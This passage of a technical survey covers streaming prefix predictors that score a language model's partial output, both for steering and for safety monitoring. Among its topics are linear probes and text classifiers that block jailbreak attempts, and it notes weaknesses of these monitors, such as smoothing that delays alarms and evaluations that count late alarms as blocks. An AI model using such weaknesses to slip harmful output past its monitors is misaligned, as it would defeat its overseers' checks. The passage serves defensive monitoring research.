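The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. Here are the targets for four prefixes of "abcab", given some made-up current scores:

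| Prefix | Current score | Target with λ = 0 | Target with λ = 0.5 | Target with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.869 | 1 |
| abc | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.938 | 1 |
| abca | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 1 |
| abcab | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With λ = 0 the target is the next prediction, and with λ = 1 it is the final label, so the loss is direct cross-entropy again. For values in between, the target comes from about 1/(1 − λ) tokens ahead on average, or 5 tokens for λ = 0.8 and 50 for λ = 0.98.

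### Why the next prediction can be the better target

Maystre and colleagues illustrate the possible gain with a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chain has T layers of W states each. It starts in a random state of the first layer and moves to a random state of the next layer at every step. After the last layer, it ends in outcome 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the correct prediction is 1/2 for every state. They ask how accurately one can estimate this value for a first-layer state from N recorded runs.

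The direct estimate uses only the runs that began in that state, about N/W of them. With W = 10 and N = 200, that is 20 runs, so the squared error is 0.25/20 = 0.0125 and the typical error is 0.11. The temporally consistent estimate averages the estimates for the second-layer states, which use every run that passed through them, wherever it began. In effect, it uses the outcomes of all 200 runs, so its squared error is 0.25/200 = 0.00125, ten times smaller, and its typical error is 0.035. In general, its squared error is W times smaller than the direct estimate's for large N, and the simulations with N = 20W matched this result.

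The whole gain comes from runs that begin differently and later pass through the same state. Strictly speaking, this never happens in text, because each state includes all the text so far. "aab" and "bab" remain different however they continue. If every prefix had its own score, the two methods would give exactly the same estimates. For example, the share of strings starting with "ab" that end up containing a "c" is the same whether one counts it directly or letter by letter.

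A neural network, however, doesn't store a separate score for every prefix. If it learns that only the number of letters and the presence of a c matter, it can treat "aab" and "bab" as the same state and pool their outcomes. Similarly, two film reviews might use different words to reach the same scathing verdict on the lead actor. How much temporal consistency helps therefore depends on how well the network recognizes such similarities. Maystre and colleagues accept that their theory does not strictly apply to language models, so support for the method comes from experiments.

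### Results on text classification

OPT-125M, a small language model with 125 million parameters, was fine-tuned on four standard datasets: OHSUMED (medical abstracts in 23 categories), IMDB (positive and negative film reviews), AG-News (news articles on four topics), and Newsgroups. The table gives the percentage of texts that each method classified correctly, averaged over ten training runs.

| Dataset | Loss | After 4 tokens | After 16 tokens | Full text |
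|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHSUMED | Direct cross-entropy | 30.5 | 65.5 | 81.1 |
| | Temporal consistency | 33.7 | 68.3 | 81.8 |
| Newsgroups | Direct cross-entropy | 27.7 | 40.1 | 89.0 |
| | Temporal consistency | 33.4 | 44.7 | 88.5 |
| IMDB | Direct cross-entropy | 63.5 | 74.7 | 94.4 |
| | Temporal consistency | 64.7 | 75.7 | 94.9 |
| AG-News | Direct cross-entropy | 80.0 | 92.6 | 94.8 |
| | Temporal consistency | 81.4 | 93.0 | 95.0 |

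Temporal consistency did better than direct cross-entropy in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was full Newsgroups texts, where it was half a point behind. The gains were largest after four tokens, as one would expect if the method works by reducing noise in the early targets. They were also larger for the datasets with about twenty classes than for those with two or four. The differences on full texts were small in both directions.

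A third approach, training a separate model for each prefix length, was more accurate than either of the others on Newsgroups after 16 tokens, at 47.3%. A single predictor for all lengths is evidently somewhat less accurate there, but training 500 models for a 500-token answer would be impractical.

Maystre and colleagues also trained larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, on OHSUMED. Models trained with direct cross-entropy had to be about ten times larger to match those trained with temporal consistency. This is their most striking result, but it comes from one dataset, and even the largest model is small by current standards.

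The additional computation per training step was negligible. In the settings they selected, however, the temporally consistent models made twice as many passes over the data as the direct ones on OHSUMED and IMDB, so the better results on those two datasets took more training computation. They chose the settings for both kinds of model by the same search, and remark that the temporally consistent models were less prone to overfitting, so being able to train for longer may be a benefit of the method.

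### Whether later predictions help in long outputs

The best λ in these tests was between 0.8 and 0.98. Yuan and colleagues recommend λ = 1 for value models that score long chains of reasoning, as does *VAPO* (2025), a related reinforcement learning method. They argue that with a lower λ, the final verdict would have almost no effect on the targets for early tokens. Its weight in the target for token t is λ^(T−t). With λ = 0.95, that weight is 0.6% a hundred tokens before the end, and these answers can be thousands of tokens long.

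That argument leaves out the later predictions, which make up the rest of the target. They reflect what the predictor has learned from verdicts on this text and others, so they pass that information back indirectly. Maystre and colleagues' IMDB results are a counterexample to the argument. The experiments used λ = 0.8 on reviews with a median length of 221 tokens, so in a typical review the verdict's direct weight at the fourth token was about 10⁻²¹. Accuracy at that token was still higher than with direct cross-entropy.

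Training a predictor to match its own later predictions is risky because those predictions may be wrong, and the loss then trains it to repeat their errors on earlier prefixes. The risk is greater in reinforcement learning, where the language model keeps changing and older predictions describe a previous version of it. This added risk doesn't arise when the base model is fixed.

Yuan and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about which λ to use for the value model either. Their full method, which uses λ = 1 for the value model and a lower λ for updating the language model, solved 41.9% of problems from a mathematics competition. A run without separate settings solved 29.4%. A run with both settings at 1 also solved 29.4%, and these two runs matched on two other measures. The comparison therefore seems to show only that the language model's update benefits from a lower λ.

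Other recent work on language models uses temporal differences without cleanly testing them against direct training. Xu and colleagues prefer temporal differences because a predictor trained directly on outcomes could rely on fixed features of the question. That is fine if the aim is to estimate the prefix value, since a hard question does lower the chance of a correct answer. Zhu and colleagues predict how well a model will answer before it has written anything, and their predictor did better than most of the five alternatives they tried. But none of those alternatives was the same network trained on final labels, so the result doesn't show what the temporal-difference loss contributed.

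Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) come closer to a direct comparison in *TDRM*. They trained a scorer for each step of a mathematical solution and used it to pick the best of 1,024 solutions to each problem. When they trained the scorer with temporal differences, the chosen solution was correct for 58.4% of problems, compared with 56.2% for an ordinary step scorer and 54.8% for one trained on outcomes. When the training target used two steps of lookahead instead of one, accuracy fell to 56.2%, the same as the ordinary step scorer's.

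Their formulas also make it doubtful that later predictions explain the gain. The target adds the later prediction to a reward for the current step, then limits the sum to between 0 and 1. A correct step has a reward of at least 1, so its target is 1 whatever the later prediction is. Rewards for incorrect steps go as low as −10, so the later prediction has little influence on those targets either. The target therefore reflects the current step more than the finished solution.

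Zhang and colleagues also report that their scores change more smoothly from step to step. This is weak evidence of quality, because the true value can change sharply from one prefix to the next, and a predictor that always gave 0.5 would be perfectly smooth.

Another way to handle noisy targets is to give the predictor more information. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) adds other attempts at the same problem to the predictor's input. The average outcome of those attempts indicates how hard the problem is, which the predictor would otherwise have to estimate from the prefix alone. This method suits training, where many attempts at each problem already exist, better than a conversation in which the model writes a single answer.

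### The running-maximum loss

A single high score is enough to stop an answer, but direct cross-entropy averages over all positions. Sharma and colleagues therefore move gradually to training on the highest score so far. They replace pₜ in the cross-entropy with

mₜ = (1 − ω)pₜ + ω max(p₁, …, pₜ)

and raise ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Suppose the predictor gives a four-token text the scores 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The total penalty depends on ω as follows:

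| ω | Penalty if the text is harmless | Penalty if the text is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.93 | 7.13 |
| 0.5 | 2.91 | 4.12 |
| 1 | 4.93 | 2.97 |

As ω rises, a false alarm on the second token of a harmless text incurs a larger penalty. In a harmful text, an alarm on the same token makes the low scores after it nearly irrelevant, which is appropriate because the system would already have stopped the answer.

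The switch is gradual to help training. When ω is 1, the penalties at the third and fourth tokens depend only on the score at the second, so the third and fourth scores receive no correction, which Sharma and colleagues found can make training unstable. Starting from the plain scores gives every position a correction early in training.

The result no longer estimates the prefix value, because a running maximum can't fall when the risk does. If training on the toy strings with ω = 1 reached the lowest possible average loss, the running maximum for a string without a c would be 0.621 at every letter, a compromise between the five true values, which fall from 0.802 to 0. The finished string would therefore still have a running maximum of 0.621, although its true value is 0.

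### The smoothed, softmax-weighted loss

Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe, which computes a logit at each token as a weighted sum of the base model's activations. They made two changes to direct cross-entropy, one of which was to smooth the logits by averaging them over the last 16 tokens at each position. If fifteen of those logits are −4 and one is 8, the average is −3.25 and the score is 0.04, whereas the token with a logit of 8 would have scored above 0.999 by itself. After training, they replace this 16-token average with a moving average that requires storing only one number.

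Smoothing also delays alarms. If the logits change from −4 to 4 at the first harmful token, the 16-token average takes eight tokens to reach zero. A higher threshold would lengthen the delay.

The other change is to weight the penalty at each position by the score there. If z̄ₜ is the smoothed logit, σ(z̄ₜ) the corresponding probability and τ a temperature, the loss is

L = Σₜ wₜ H(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

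The weights are a *softmax*, a standard formula that turns a list of numbers into positive weights summing to one. A very high temperature makes them equal, while a temperature near zero puts nearly all the weight on the highest score. Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1. For three positions with smoothed logits −3, −3 and 3, the third then has 99.5% of the weight:

| Label of the exchange | Unweighted average penalty | Weighted penalty |
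|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

Without weights, the predictor's loss would be higher on the harmful exchange, where it gave the right answer at the end, than on the harmless one, where it raised a false alarm. With the weights, the loss is higher on the harmless exchange.

They also lower the best score for a harmless opening shared by two equally common exchanges, one that turns harmful and one that stays harmless. With direct cross-entropy, the best score is 0.5. Suppose the probe gives the harmful continuation a logit of 6 and the harmless one a logit of −6. The two weighted penalties then add up to about 0.70 if the opening scores 0.5, and about 0.05 if it scores 0.05.

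A later paper, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), applies the same weights to separately labelled chunks of a conversation, but treats the weights as constants during training. In the harmful exchange in the table, training with constant weights pushes the two low logits slightly upwards, towards the label. If training can also change the weights, as the original formula allows, it can reduce the loss by shifting weight away from those positions, and the net push on their logits is downwards.

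The weighting applies to penalties, so the probe still makes a prediction at each token. The "softmax probe" in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) instead weights the logits and combines them into one score for the whole exchange. The names are easy to confuse, but a developer who needs a score while the text is being written can't use the two interchangeably.

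### How much smoothing and weighting contribute

Cunningham and colleagues tested smoothing and weighting, separately and together, on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons out of a model. They set each probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Either change alone reduced the share of attacks that the probe let through, and the two together reduced it most, to about 1.4% when the probe read all of the model's layers.

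The combination also did better than the running-maximum loss, with or without the gradual switch. That loss may still have been right for Sharma and colleagues' own classifier, because they trained a whole language model, which can adjust its internal processing to suit the loss, while a linear probe can only reweight existing activations. A window of 16 tokens was about the best, and shorter or much longer windows did worse.

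Fixing the rate of false alarms makes this a fair comparison of detectors at one operating point, but it doesn't measure timing. An attack counted as blocked if the probe raised an alarm at any point in the exchange, even after the model had written most of the harmful answer. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may understate how many attacks succeed. It also doesn't penalize delays caused by smoothing or by the weighted loss, which tends to delay the alarm until harm is visible. A shorter window might do better on a test that counted the harmful tokens written before the alarm.

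### Which scores can serve as probabilities

Cross-entropy is a *strictly proper* loss, meaning that only the true probability minimizes it on average. The best possible predictor under direct cross-entropy therefore outputs the prefix value, and the same holds for temporal consistency once the later predictions are correct. *Calibrating World Action Models* (2026), a paper on robot control, proves this for the λ version with cross-entropy, provided that the controller stays fixed and generates the training runs itself. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) relies on cross-entropy being strictly proper to get usable probabilities from a model that checks several solutions at once.

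These claims assume unlimited data and a flexible enough network. A real predictor can still be overconfident, and unrepresentative or rebalanced training texts will shift its scores. Direct cross-entropy and temporal consistency are at least designed to produce a probability, so a developer can reasonably treat any deviation from it as an error to reduce.

The running-maximum and softmax-weighted losses also use cross-entropy, but the first applies it to a score that can't fall, and the second weights it by amounts that depend on the score itself. Neither loss is minimized by predicting the prefix value. This does no harm when the score is only compared with a threshold, because the developer sets the threshold by counting false alarms on real conversations.

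Steering is different, because it uses the score in Bayes' rule. Suppose a base model gives two candidate tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and 50% of completions become harmful after the first token but only 5% after the second. With the true values, steering towards harmless text multiplies the tokens' probabilities by 0.5 and 0.95, which gives 34% and 66% after rescaling. But if neither token is harmful in itself, a predictor trained to give low scores until harm is visible might score both at 0.05. Both probabilities are then multiplied by 0.95 and return to 50% after rescaling, so the steering has no effect.

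A developer can check for this by sampling rollouts from prefixes with similar scores and comparing the score with the share of rollouts that become harmful. If the scores are consistently too high or too low, a correction fitted to those rollouts can fix them. But such a correction can't separate the two tokens in this example, because they have the same score and would get the same corrected score. Steering would need a predictor trained with a different loss.

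## Choosing what the predictor reads

A developer also has to choose the predictor's input, because a good loss can't make up for missing information or for a score that takes too long to compute. Most predictors read either the text or the base model's activations. Two alternatives from older work in statistics are to compare how probable the prefix is under a separate language model for each class, and to replace the base model with a simpler one whose future behavior a program can calculate exactly. These designs differ in compute, accuracy, the access they need and how much work it takes to adapt them to a new base model.

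### Separate classifiers that read the text

A text classifier needs only the prompt and the output so far, so it works with any base model, including one that a developer can reach only through another company's interface. However, it requires running a second language model. The classifier performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

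Many classifiers for finished texts write out their verdict in words, which would be slow to repeat after every token. Streaming classifiers instead use a small output layer to convert the network's internal state at each token into a probability. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a recent one with 0.8 billion parameters, trained on boundary labels. On an otherwise idle H100, a high-end graphics processor, it takes 22.2 milliseconds to score one new token. It can score one token from each of 64 answers in 23.7 milliseconds, or 0.37 milliseconds per token.

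The lower figure is right for estimating computing costs but not delay, because each token's score arrives 23.7 milliseconds after the token does. A base model that writes a token every 20 milliseconds would gradually get ahead of this classifier, however many answers share the processor. Lenin and colleagues attribute most of the single-answer time to the overhead of launching each calculation. They expect that a standard optimization, which they did not apply, would reduce it.

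Larger classifiers are only slightly more accurate. Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard at three sizes, and its average F1 on six sets of responses was 80.2 with 1 billion parameters, 81.0 with 3 billion and 81.9 with 8 billion. HaloGuard 2.0 scored 83.6 on the same six sets despite its smaller size. However, its developers collected the errors an earlier version made on those sets and wrote new training examples to correct them. They excluded the test responses themselves, but the score probably still overstates how well the classifier would do on unfamiliar data.

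Lenin and colleagues' account of the earlier version is more useful because it shows how a text classifier can do well without reading the answer. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could often infer the label from the prompt alone. They tested it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

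A classifier can reasonably judge by the prompt before an answer begins, but doing so is a serious fault once the model has started to refuse. To correct this, the developers trained the classifier on matched pairs of safe and unsafe responses. When different models wrote the two responses, accuracy on held-out pairs rose to 88%, but average F1 on the six test sets rose by only 0.16 points. The developers suspect that the classifier had partly learned to recognize each model's writing style, so they then had the same model write both responses in each pair.

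### Probes on the base model's activations

The base model has already processed the text in order to write the next token, and a probe reuses that work. In a linear probe, each activation requires one multiplication and one addition. Cunningham and colleagues work out the cost for Gemma 3 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, taking it to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

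A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion operations per token, 21,000 times as many as the probe. The base model needs about 54 billion, so the classifier adds 15% to the computation and the probe adds less than a thousandth of 1%. Even with twice as many layers and twice as many activations in each, the probe would need only about one five-thousandth of the classifier's computation.

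Some activation-based predictors need more computation than this. *ShieldHead* (2025), by Xuan, Mao and colleagues, adds a small safety classifier to the model's output layer and scores each token. *Kelp* reads intermediate activations and keeps a compact memory of the risk so far. It has 20 million trainable parameters and adds less than half a millisecond per token. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks how the base model's activations change during generation, without using a trained safety model.

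*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the detector choose which layers to read at each token. The detector has 15.6 million trainable parameters, far fewer than any of the text classifiers above, yet it added 2.33 milliseconds per token and made a typical request 12% slower. It is slow for its size partly because it has to run several small calculations in sequence after every token.

The best number of layers depends on the kind of probe. For their linear probe, Cunningham and colleagues got the best results with all layers, and every smaller selection let more attacks through. Wei and colleagues found that four layers per token were enough:

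| Layers read per token | F1 if any alarm during the response counts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91.9 |
| 2 | 93.2 |
| 4 | 93.6 |
| 9 | 93.2 |

The test set had 1,000 responses, and each setting was trained once. The two-layer and four-layer settings differed by about four mistakes, so the only clear difference is that a single layer does worse, a result found in both papers. Extra layers add almost no computation to a linear probe, so there is little reason to leave any out.

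Adding token-by-token layer selection to a simple baseline raised F1 only from 86.05 to 86.09. Changing the training targets raised F1 much more, from 87.5 to 93.6. Wei and colleagues began by giving every token of a harmful response the final label, then gradually shifted the positive labels towards the places where the detector's own score had risen in the previous pass. Compared with using final labels throughout training, this reduced false alarms from 137 to 38 but increased missed harmful responses from 10 to 31. Because training also penalizes any fall in the score, the resulting model detects harm rather than estimating the prefix value.

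The *ADTGuard* detector worked almost as well on the activations of models that only read the responses as on those of the model that wrote them. Qwen3-8B wrote all the responses in the test set above, and the detector scored 93.6 with activations from the base version of Qwen3-8B, 93.1 with Llama 3.1 8B and 93.5 with Gemma 7B. The useful information was evidently available to any capable model reading the text, so these results give little support to the idea that activations reveal what a model is about to write before the text shows it. A developer without access to the generating model's activations could therefore run a probe on an open model that reads the same output, though running the second model takes extra compute.

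A probe is also specific to its model. Activations have no fixed meaning across models, and further training of the same model can change them. Wei and colleagues trained a separate detector for every combination of model and dataset, 15 in all. Kavumba and colleagues cite this dependence as a reason to read text instead. The objection is weaker for a company that owns the base model. A linear probe on Gemma 3 27B would have about 190,000 weights, and most of the work in retraining it is running the new model over the training texts. Cunningham and colleagues could train several versions of a probe at once on the same freshly computed activations, and using more than a quarter of their data did not improve the results. The company would still have to set a new alarm threshold and repeat its tests after each change to the model.

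### Combining a probe with a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers. One was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, and the other on an internal model about a third the size of Haiku. With every threshold again set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe let through slightly more attacks than the Haiku classifier and fewer than the smaller one. But it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests, which a threshold based on general conversations would not prevent.

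The best detector was a combination of the probe and the Haiku classifier. It averages their logits:

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

If the text classifier gives an exchange a logit of −1 and the probe gives it 3, their average is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. Averaging the two stopped more attacks than either detector alone. It also did better than the two text classifiers together, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run.

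Averaging helps most when detectors make different mistakes. Suppose the errors in two logits each have standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. The error in the average then has standard deviation √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.97 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.87 when ρ is 0.5. On the jailbreak attempts, the probe and the Haiku classifier ranked exchanges less similarly than the two text classifiers did, which fits this explanation. The probe was nearly as good as the Haiku classifier, so a difference in quality is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

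It is less certain that the activations themselves supply the missing information. The probe reads activations from a larger model than either text classifier is built on, and its training labels came from another classifier, built on Sonnet 4. A text classifier built on a model that large might have complemented the Haiku classifier just as well, though it would have needed far more compute. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weight α on the test data, but this probably inflated the results only slightly, since equal weights were close to the best.

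### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a class given the text. A generative classifier works in the opposite direction. It has a language model for each class and calculates how probable each would make the text. For a prefix x and an attribute A, Bayes' rule then gives

P(A | x) = P(A) P(x | A) / [P(A) P(x | A) + P(not A) P(x | not A)]

The five-letter toy model shows how this works. Let A be "the finished string has no c", and let the prefix be "ab". Of the 32 strings with no c, 8 begin with "ab", as do 19 of the 211 strings that contain one. Therefore:

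| | No c | Contains a c |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all strings | 32/243 | 211/243 |
| Probability of "ab" within the class | 8/32 | 19/211 |
| Product | 8/243 | 19/243 |

Dividing 8/243 by the sum of the two products gives 8/27, the prefix value calculated earlier. Bayes' rule is exact here because the class models describe how strings that will have the attribute once finished begin. With a model of text that merely has the attribute so far, the calculation would give a different quantity.

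The same models can score every possible next letter at once. After "ab", the model of strings without a c assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 to "a", "b" and "c". The model of strings with a c assigns 5/19, 5/19 and 9/19. Bayes' rule turns these into prefix values of 4/9 for "aba", 4/9 for "abb" and 0 for "abc", without running either model on the longer prefixes.

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses a small language model to guide a larger one, mainly because this allows it to score every candidate next token in few runs. An ordinary classifier that scores one text at a time would have to run once for each candidate token, or about 50,000 times per step with a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, an early OpenAI model. *GeDi* runs its small model twice per step, once with a code for the desired class before the text and once with a code for the opposite class. The small model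 and the larger model have to share a tokenizer so that their candidate tokens match.

Errors build up in this calculation because the probability of a prefix is a product over its tokens. If the difference between the two class models' log-probabilities is off by 0.05 per token, always in the same direction, the odds are wrong by a factor of 1.05 after one token and about 150 after a hundred. That error alone is enough to make the classifier nearly certain. *GeDi* counters this by dividing each class model's log-probability for the prefix by the number of tokens in the prefix.

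The correction also weakens genuine evidence. If the two classes have equal weight, the correct probability of "no c" after "ab" is 0.735. Dividing the log-probabilities by 2 lowers it to 0.625, even though both class models are perfect. The new score may work well for steering, but it no longer estimates the prefix value.

Most of what a language model learns is grammar and facts that both classes share, so good models of each class can still make a poor classifier. *GeDi* therefore adds a second training loss that rewards a high probability for the correct class, computed with Bayes' rule. The method's advantage matters less now than it did in 2020, because a text classifier can check a stream of tokens with one run per token. Generative classifiers now mainly make sense for scoring many candidates at each step.

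### Replacing the base model with one that can be solved exactly

The last design accounts for future tokens directly. It uses a model much simpler than a large language model, usually a *hidden Markov model*, so that a short calculation gives its exact prefix value. At each step, a hidden Markov model is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. The current state determines the probabilities of the token it produces and of the next state. Given the current state, future tokens don't depend on earlier ones.

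*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) uses such a model to steer text. Its method is unrelated to the hazard-based detector also called TRACE. It first samples 10 million texts from the base model and trains a hidden Markov model with 4,096 states to imitate them. For each attribute, it then fits a simple classifier that gives every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 and scores a text by multiplying the weights of its tokens.

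A model with two states, calm and rough, is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose it writes three letters, each a, b or c. It writes c with probability 0.1 in the calm state and 0.5 in the rough state, and a and b split the remaining probability equally. The model is equally likely to start in either state, and before each later letter it switches states with probability 0.2. The attribute is that the output contains no c, so a and b have weight 1 and c has weight 0.

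The calculation starts at the end of the text and works backwards. With no letters left, nothing more can go wrong, so the chance of avoiding a c is 1 in both states. With one letter left, a model in the calm state has a chance of

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

The two terms cover staying calm and turning rough, each multiplied by the chance that the new state produces no c. For two letters left, the program multiplies each term by the value already found for one letter left:

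0.8 × 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.648

Repeating this for both states fills in a small table:

| Letters left | Calm | Rough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.380 |

The program can fill in the table before any text exists, because the table does not depend on the prefix. As each token arrives, the program only has to update the probabilities of the hidden states. If the first letter is an a, the calm state would have produced it with probability 0.45 and the rough state with 0.25. The chance that the model is calm is therefore 0.45/0.70, or 0.643. The prefix value is the average of the table's bottom row with these probabilities:

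0.643 × 0.648 + 0.357 × 0.380 ≈ 0.552

This calculation requires no sampling. Each letter added to the text triples the number of possible strings but adds only one row to the table. For an actual text, the program also multiplies the result by the weights of the tokens already written. Weng and colleagues report that the whole method makes generation about 10% slower. Fitting the classifier for a new attribute takes at most about ten seconds.

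*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to strict rules, in a system called Ctrl-G. Each rule is expressed as a *finite automaton*, a machine that reads a text token by token and moves between a few states. For the rule that the phrase "gets cold" must appear, one state means that no part of the phrase has just appeared, another that the last word was "gets", and a third that the phrase is complete. The backward table has an entry for every combination of a hidden state and an automaton state. To fill in an entry, the program groups the possible next tokens by the automaton state they lead to, adds up the probabilities in each group, and multiplies by the entries one step later. At the end of the text, an entry is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't.

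### Where the approximation has moved

These calculations are exact for the hidden Markov model, but the prefix value is defined on the base model, which the hidden Markov model only approximates. A trained prefix predictor instead approximates the prefix value directly. The hidden Markov model has to summarize the prompt and everything written so far as a set of probabilities over its hidden states. That summary may be enough to predict the tone of a passage, but it is unlikely to show whether a half-finished proof will succeed.

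The substitute can also be large. For a base model with 7 billion parameters, Zhang, Kung and colleagues used a substitute with 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters. Ctrl-G satisfied every rule in their main tests, but this doesn't show that its probabilities were accurate, because it prevents violations simply by giving a value of zero to any token that makes the rule impossible to satisfy. Errors in the other values affect how natural the text is.

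Weng and colleagues make a further approximation by having the classifier multiply token weights, so a word counts the same in an insult as in a complaint about one. They measured the loss in accuracy on toxicity scores, where their classifier had a cross-entropy of 0.386 and a neural network had 0.007. Long texts are also a problem, since 500 tokens with a weight of 0.99 each give a product of less than 0.01.

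Their steered text was still less toxic than text from methods with neural classifiers, including *GeDi* and *FUDGE*. They conclude that an exact calculation about the future can make up for a crude classifier. This is plausible for toxicity, where individual words matter a lot. But the methods also differed in training data and steering strength, and the comparison evaluated the generated text, not how closely each method's estimates matched rollout results.

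Each new base model needs a new substitute. For GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion parameters, sampling the texts took about 18 hours on one graphics processor, and training took two more. Sampling from a much larger model would take far longer. The design therefore suits uses where the base model stays the same and the attributes change often, while a text classifier is the better choice when the base model changes often and the attributes stay the same.

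### Matching the design to the situation

| Situation | Suitable design | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the base model's activations | Text classifier | Requires running a second language model |
| Tight limit on delay or computation | Linear probe on all layers | Requires access to activations |
| Frequent changes of base model | Text classifier, or a probe if the developer can retrain and retest it each time | New models may write in ways the classifier has not met |
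| Serious harm, with full access to the model | Probe and text classifier, with averaged logits | Two detectors to maintain |
| Scores needed for every candidate token | Generative classifier | Errors accumulate over long prefixes |
| Many new attributes that depend mostly on word choice | Hidden Markov model with token weights | Ignores context in judging words |
| A strict rule, such as a phrase that must appear | Hidden Markov model with a finite automaton | Large substitute model, tied to one base model |
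| Correctness of a long argument | Text classifier or probe | Needs many judged examples |

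## Testing a predictor and finding how early it can know

It is better to score a prefix predictor separately at several lengths, for example after 0, 10, 50 and 200 tokens, than to report one overall accuracy figure, which mixes prefixes whose outcome is still open with prefixes whose outcome is obvious. For test data, the developer keeps some prompts out of training, the base model writes completions for them, and the judge labels the completions. All answers to a prompt should go in either the training set or the test set, since otherwise the predictor can do well by recognizing the prompt.

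The length of a partial answer should be measured in tokens rather than as a fraction of the finished answer, because that fraction is unknown while the model is still writing. However, some answers end sooner than others, so results at different token counts can describe different sets of answers. For example, if refusals usually end within 40 tokens, the answers that reach 200 tokens are mostly compliant. Keeping each finished answer in the later groups, with the predictor's last score for it, makes results at different lengths comparable.

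### Scores to report at each length

*ROC AUC* measures how well a predictor ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Maystre and colleagues' predictor for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, reached almost 0.7 after only eight tokens of the solution.

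ROC AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Evaluating the scores as probabilities therefore requires a second measure. The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the score and y is the final label. *Log loss* is the average cross-entropy. Lower is better for both.

*Calibration* means that among prefixes with a score of about 0.3, about 30% of the completions have the attribute. It needs to be checked separately at each prefix length, because errors at different lengths can cancel. Suppose that among prefixes scored 0.3, the attribute appears in 40% of completions when the prefix is 20 tokens long and in 20% when it is 200 tokens long. With equal numbers of both, the pooled rate is 30%, so the predictor looks perfectly calibrated. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a predictor that gives every toy string a 0.868 chance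 of containing a c is perfectly calibrated but has a ROC AUC of 0.5.

The table shows what a perfect predictor of "contains a c" would score on the five-letter toy strings:

| Letters read | ROC AUC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.114 | 0.390 |
| 1 | 0.692 | 0.106 | 0.331 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.093 | 0.270 |
| 3 | 0.905 | 0.073 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 0.962 | 0.044 | 0.126 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

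### The limit that no predictor can pass

The perfect predictor makes errors in every row but the last, because the rest of the string is random. For a prefix with value V, the expected squared error of a score p is

V(1 − p)² + (1 − V)p² = V(1 − V) + (p − V)²

The second term is zero when the score equals the prefix value, but the first does not depend on the score. The expected Brier score at a given length therefore cannot fall below the average of V(1 − V) over the prefixes of that length. After two letters, 4/9 of the toy prefixes contain no c and have V = 0.704, so V(1 − V) is 0.209. The others already contain a c and contribute nothing, so the average is 0.093, as in the table.

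This limit applies to probes as well as text classifiers, because the base model computes its activations from the prefix alone. The corresponding limit for log loss is the average of −V log V − (1 − V) log(1 − V).

The limit helps to interpret a poor early result. If every prefix at 10 tokens has a value of 0.5, the best possible Brier score is 0.25, and a predictor that always gives 0.5 achieves it. More training data or a larger network would not help. If the limit is 0.05 and the predictor scores 0.25, the prefix contains information that the predictor isn't using. The difference between the score and the limit is the average squared error in the predictor's estimates of the prefix value.

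### Estimating the limit with rollouts

Finding the limit requires estimating V from rollouts by the base model under its normal sampling settings. With sixteen independent yes-or-no rollouts and V = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/16) = 0.125, so an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with true values from about 0.25 to 0.75.

Such estimates are too rough to judge one prefix but good enough for an average over hundreds. Taking 200 prefixes at each of five lengths requires 16,000 completions. The average of v(1 − v), where v is the share of rollouts with the attribute, comes out at 15/16 of its true value, so the developer should multiply it by 16/15. Even a perfect predictor will differ from the rollout estimates by an average squared amount of V(1 − V)/16, so the developer should subtract this amount from the predictor's measured squared error.

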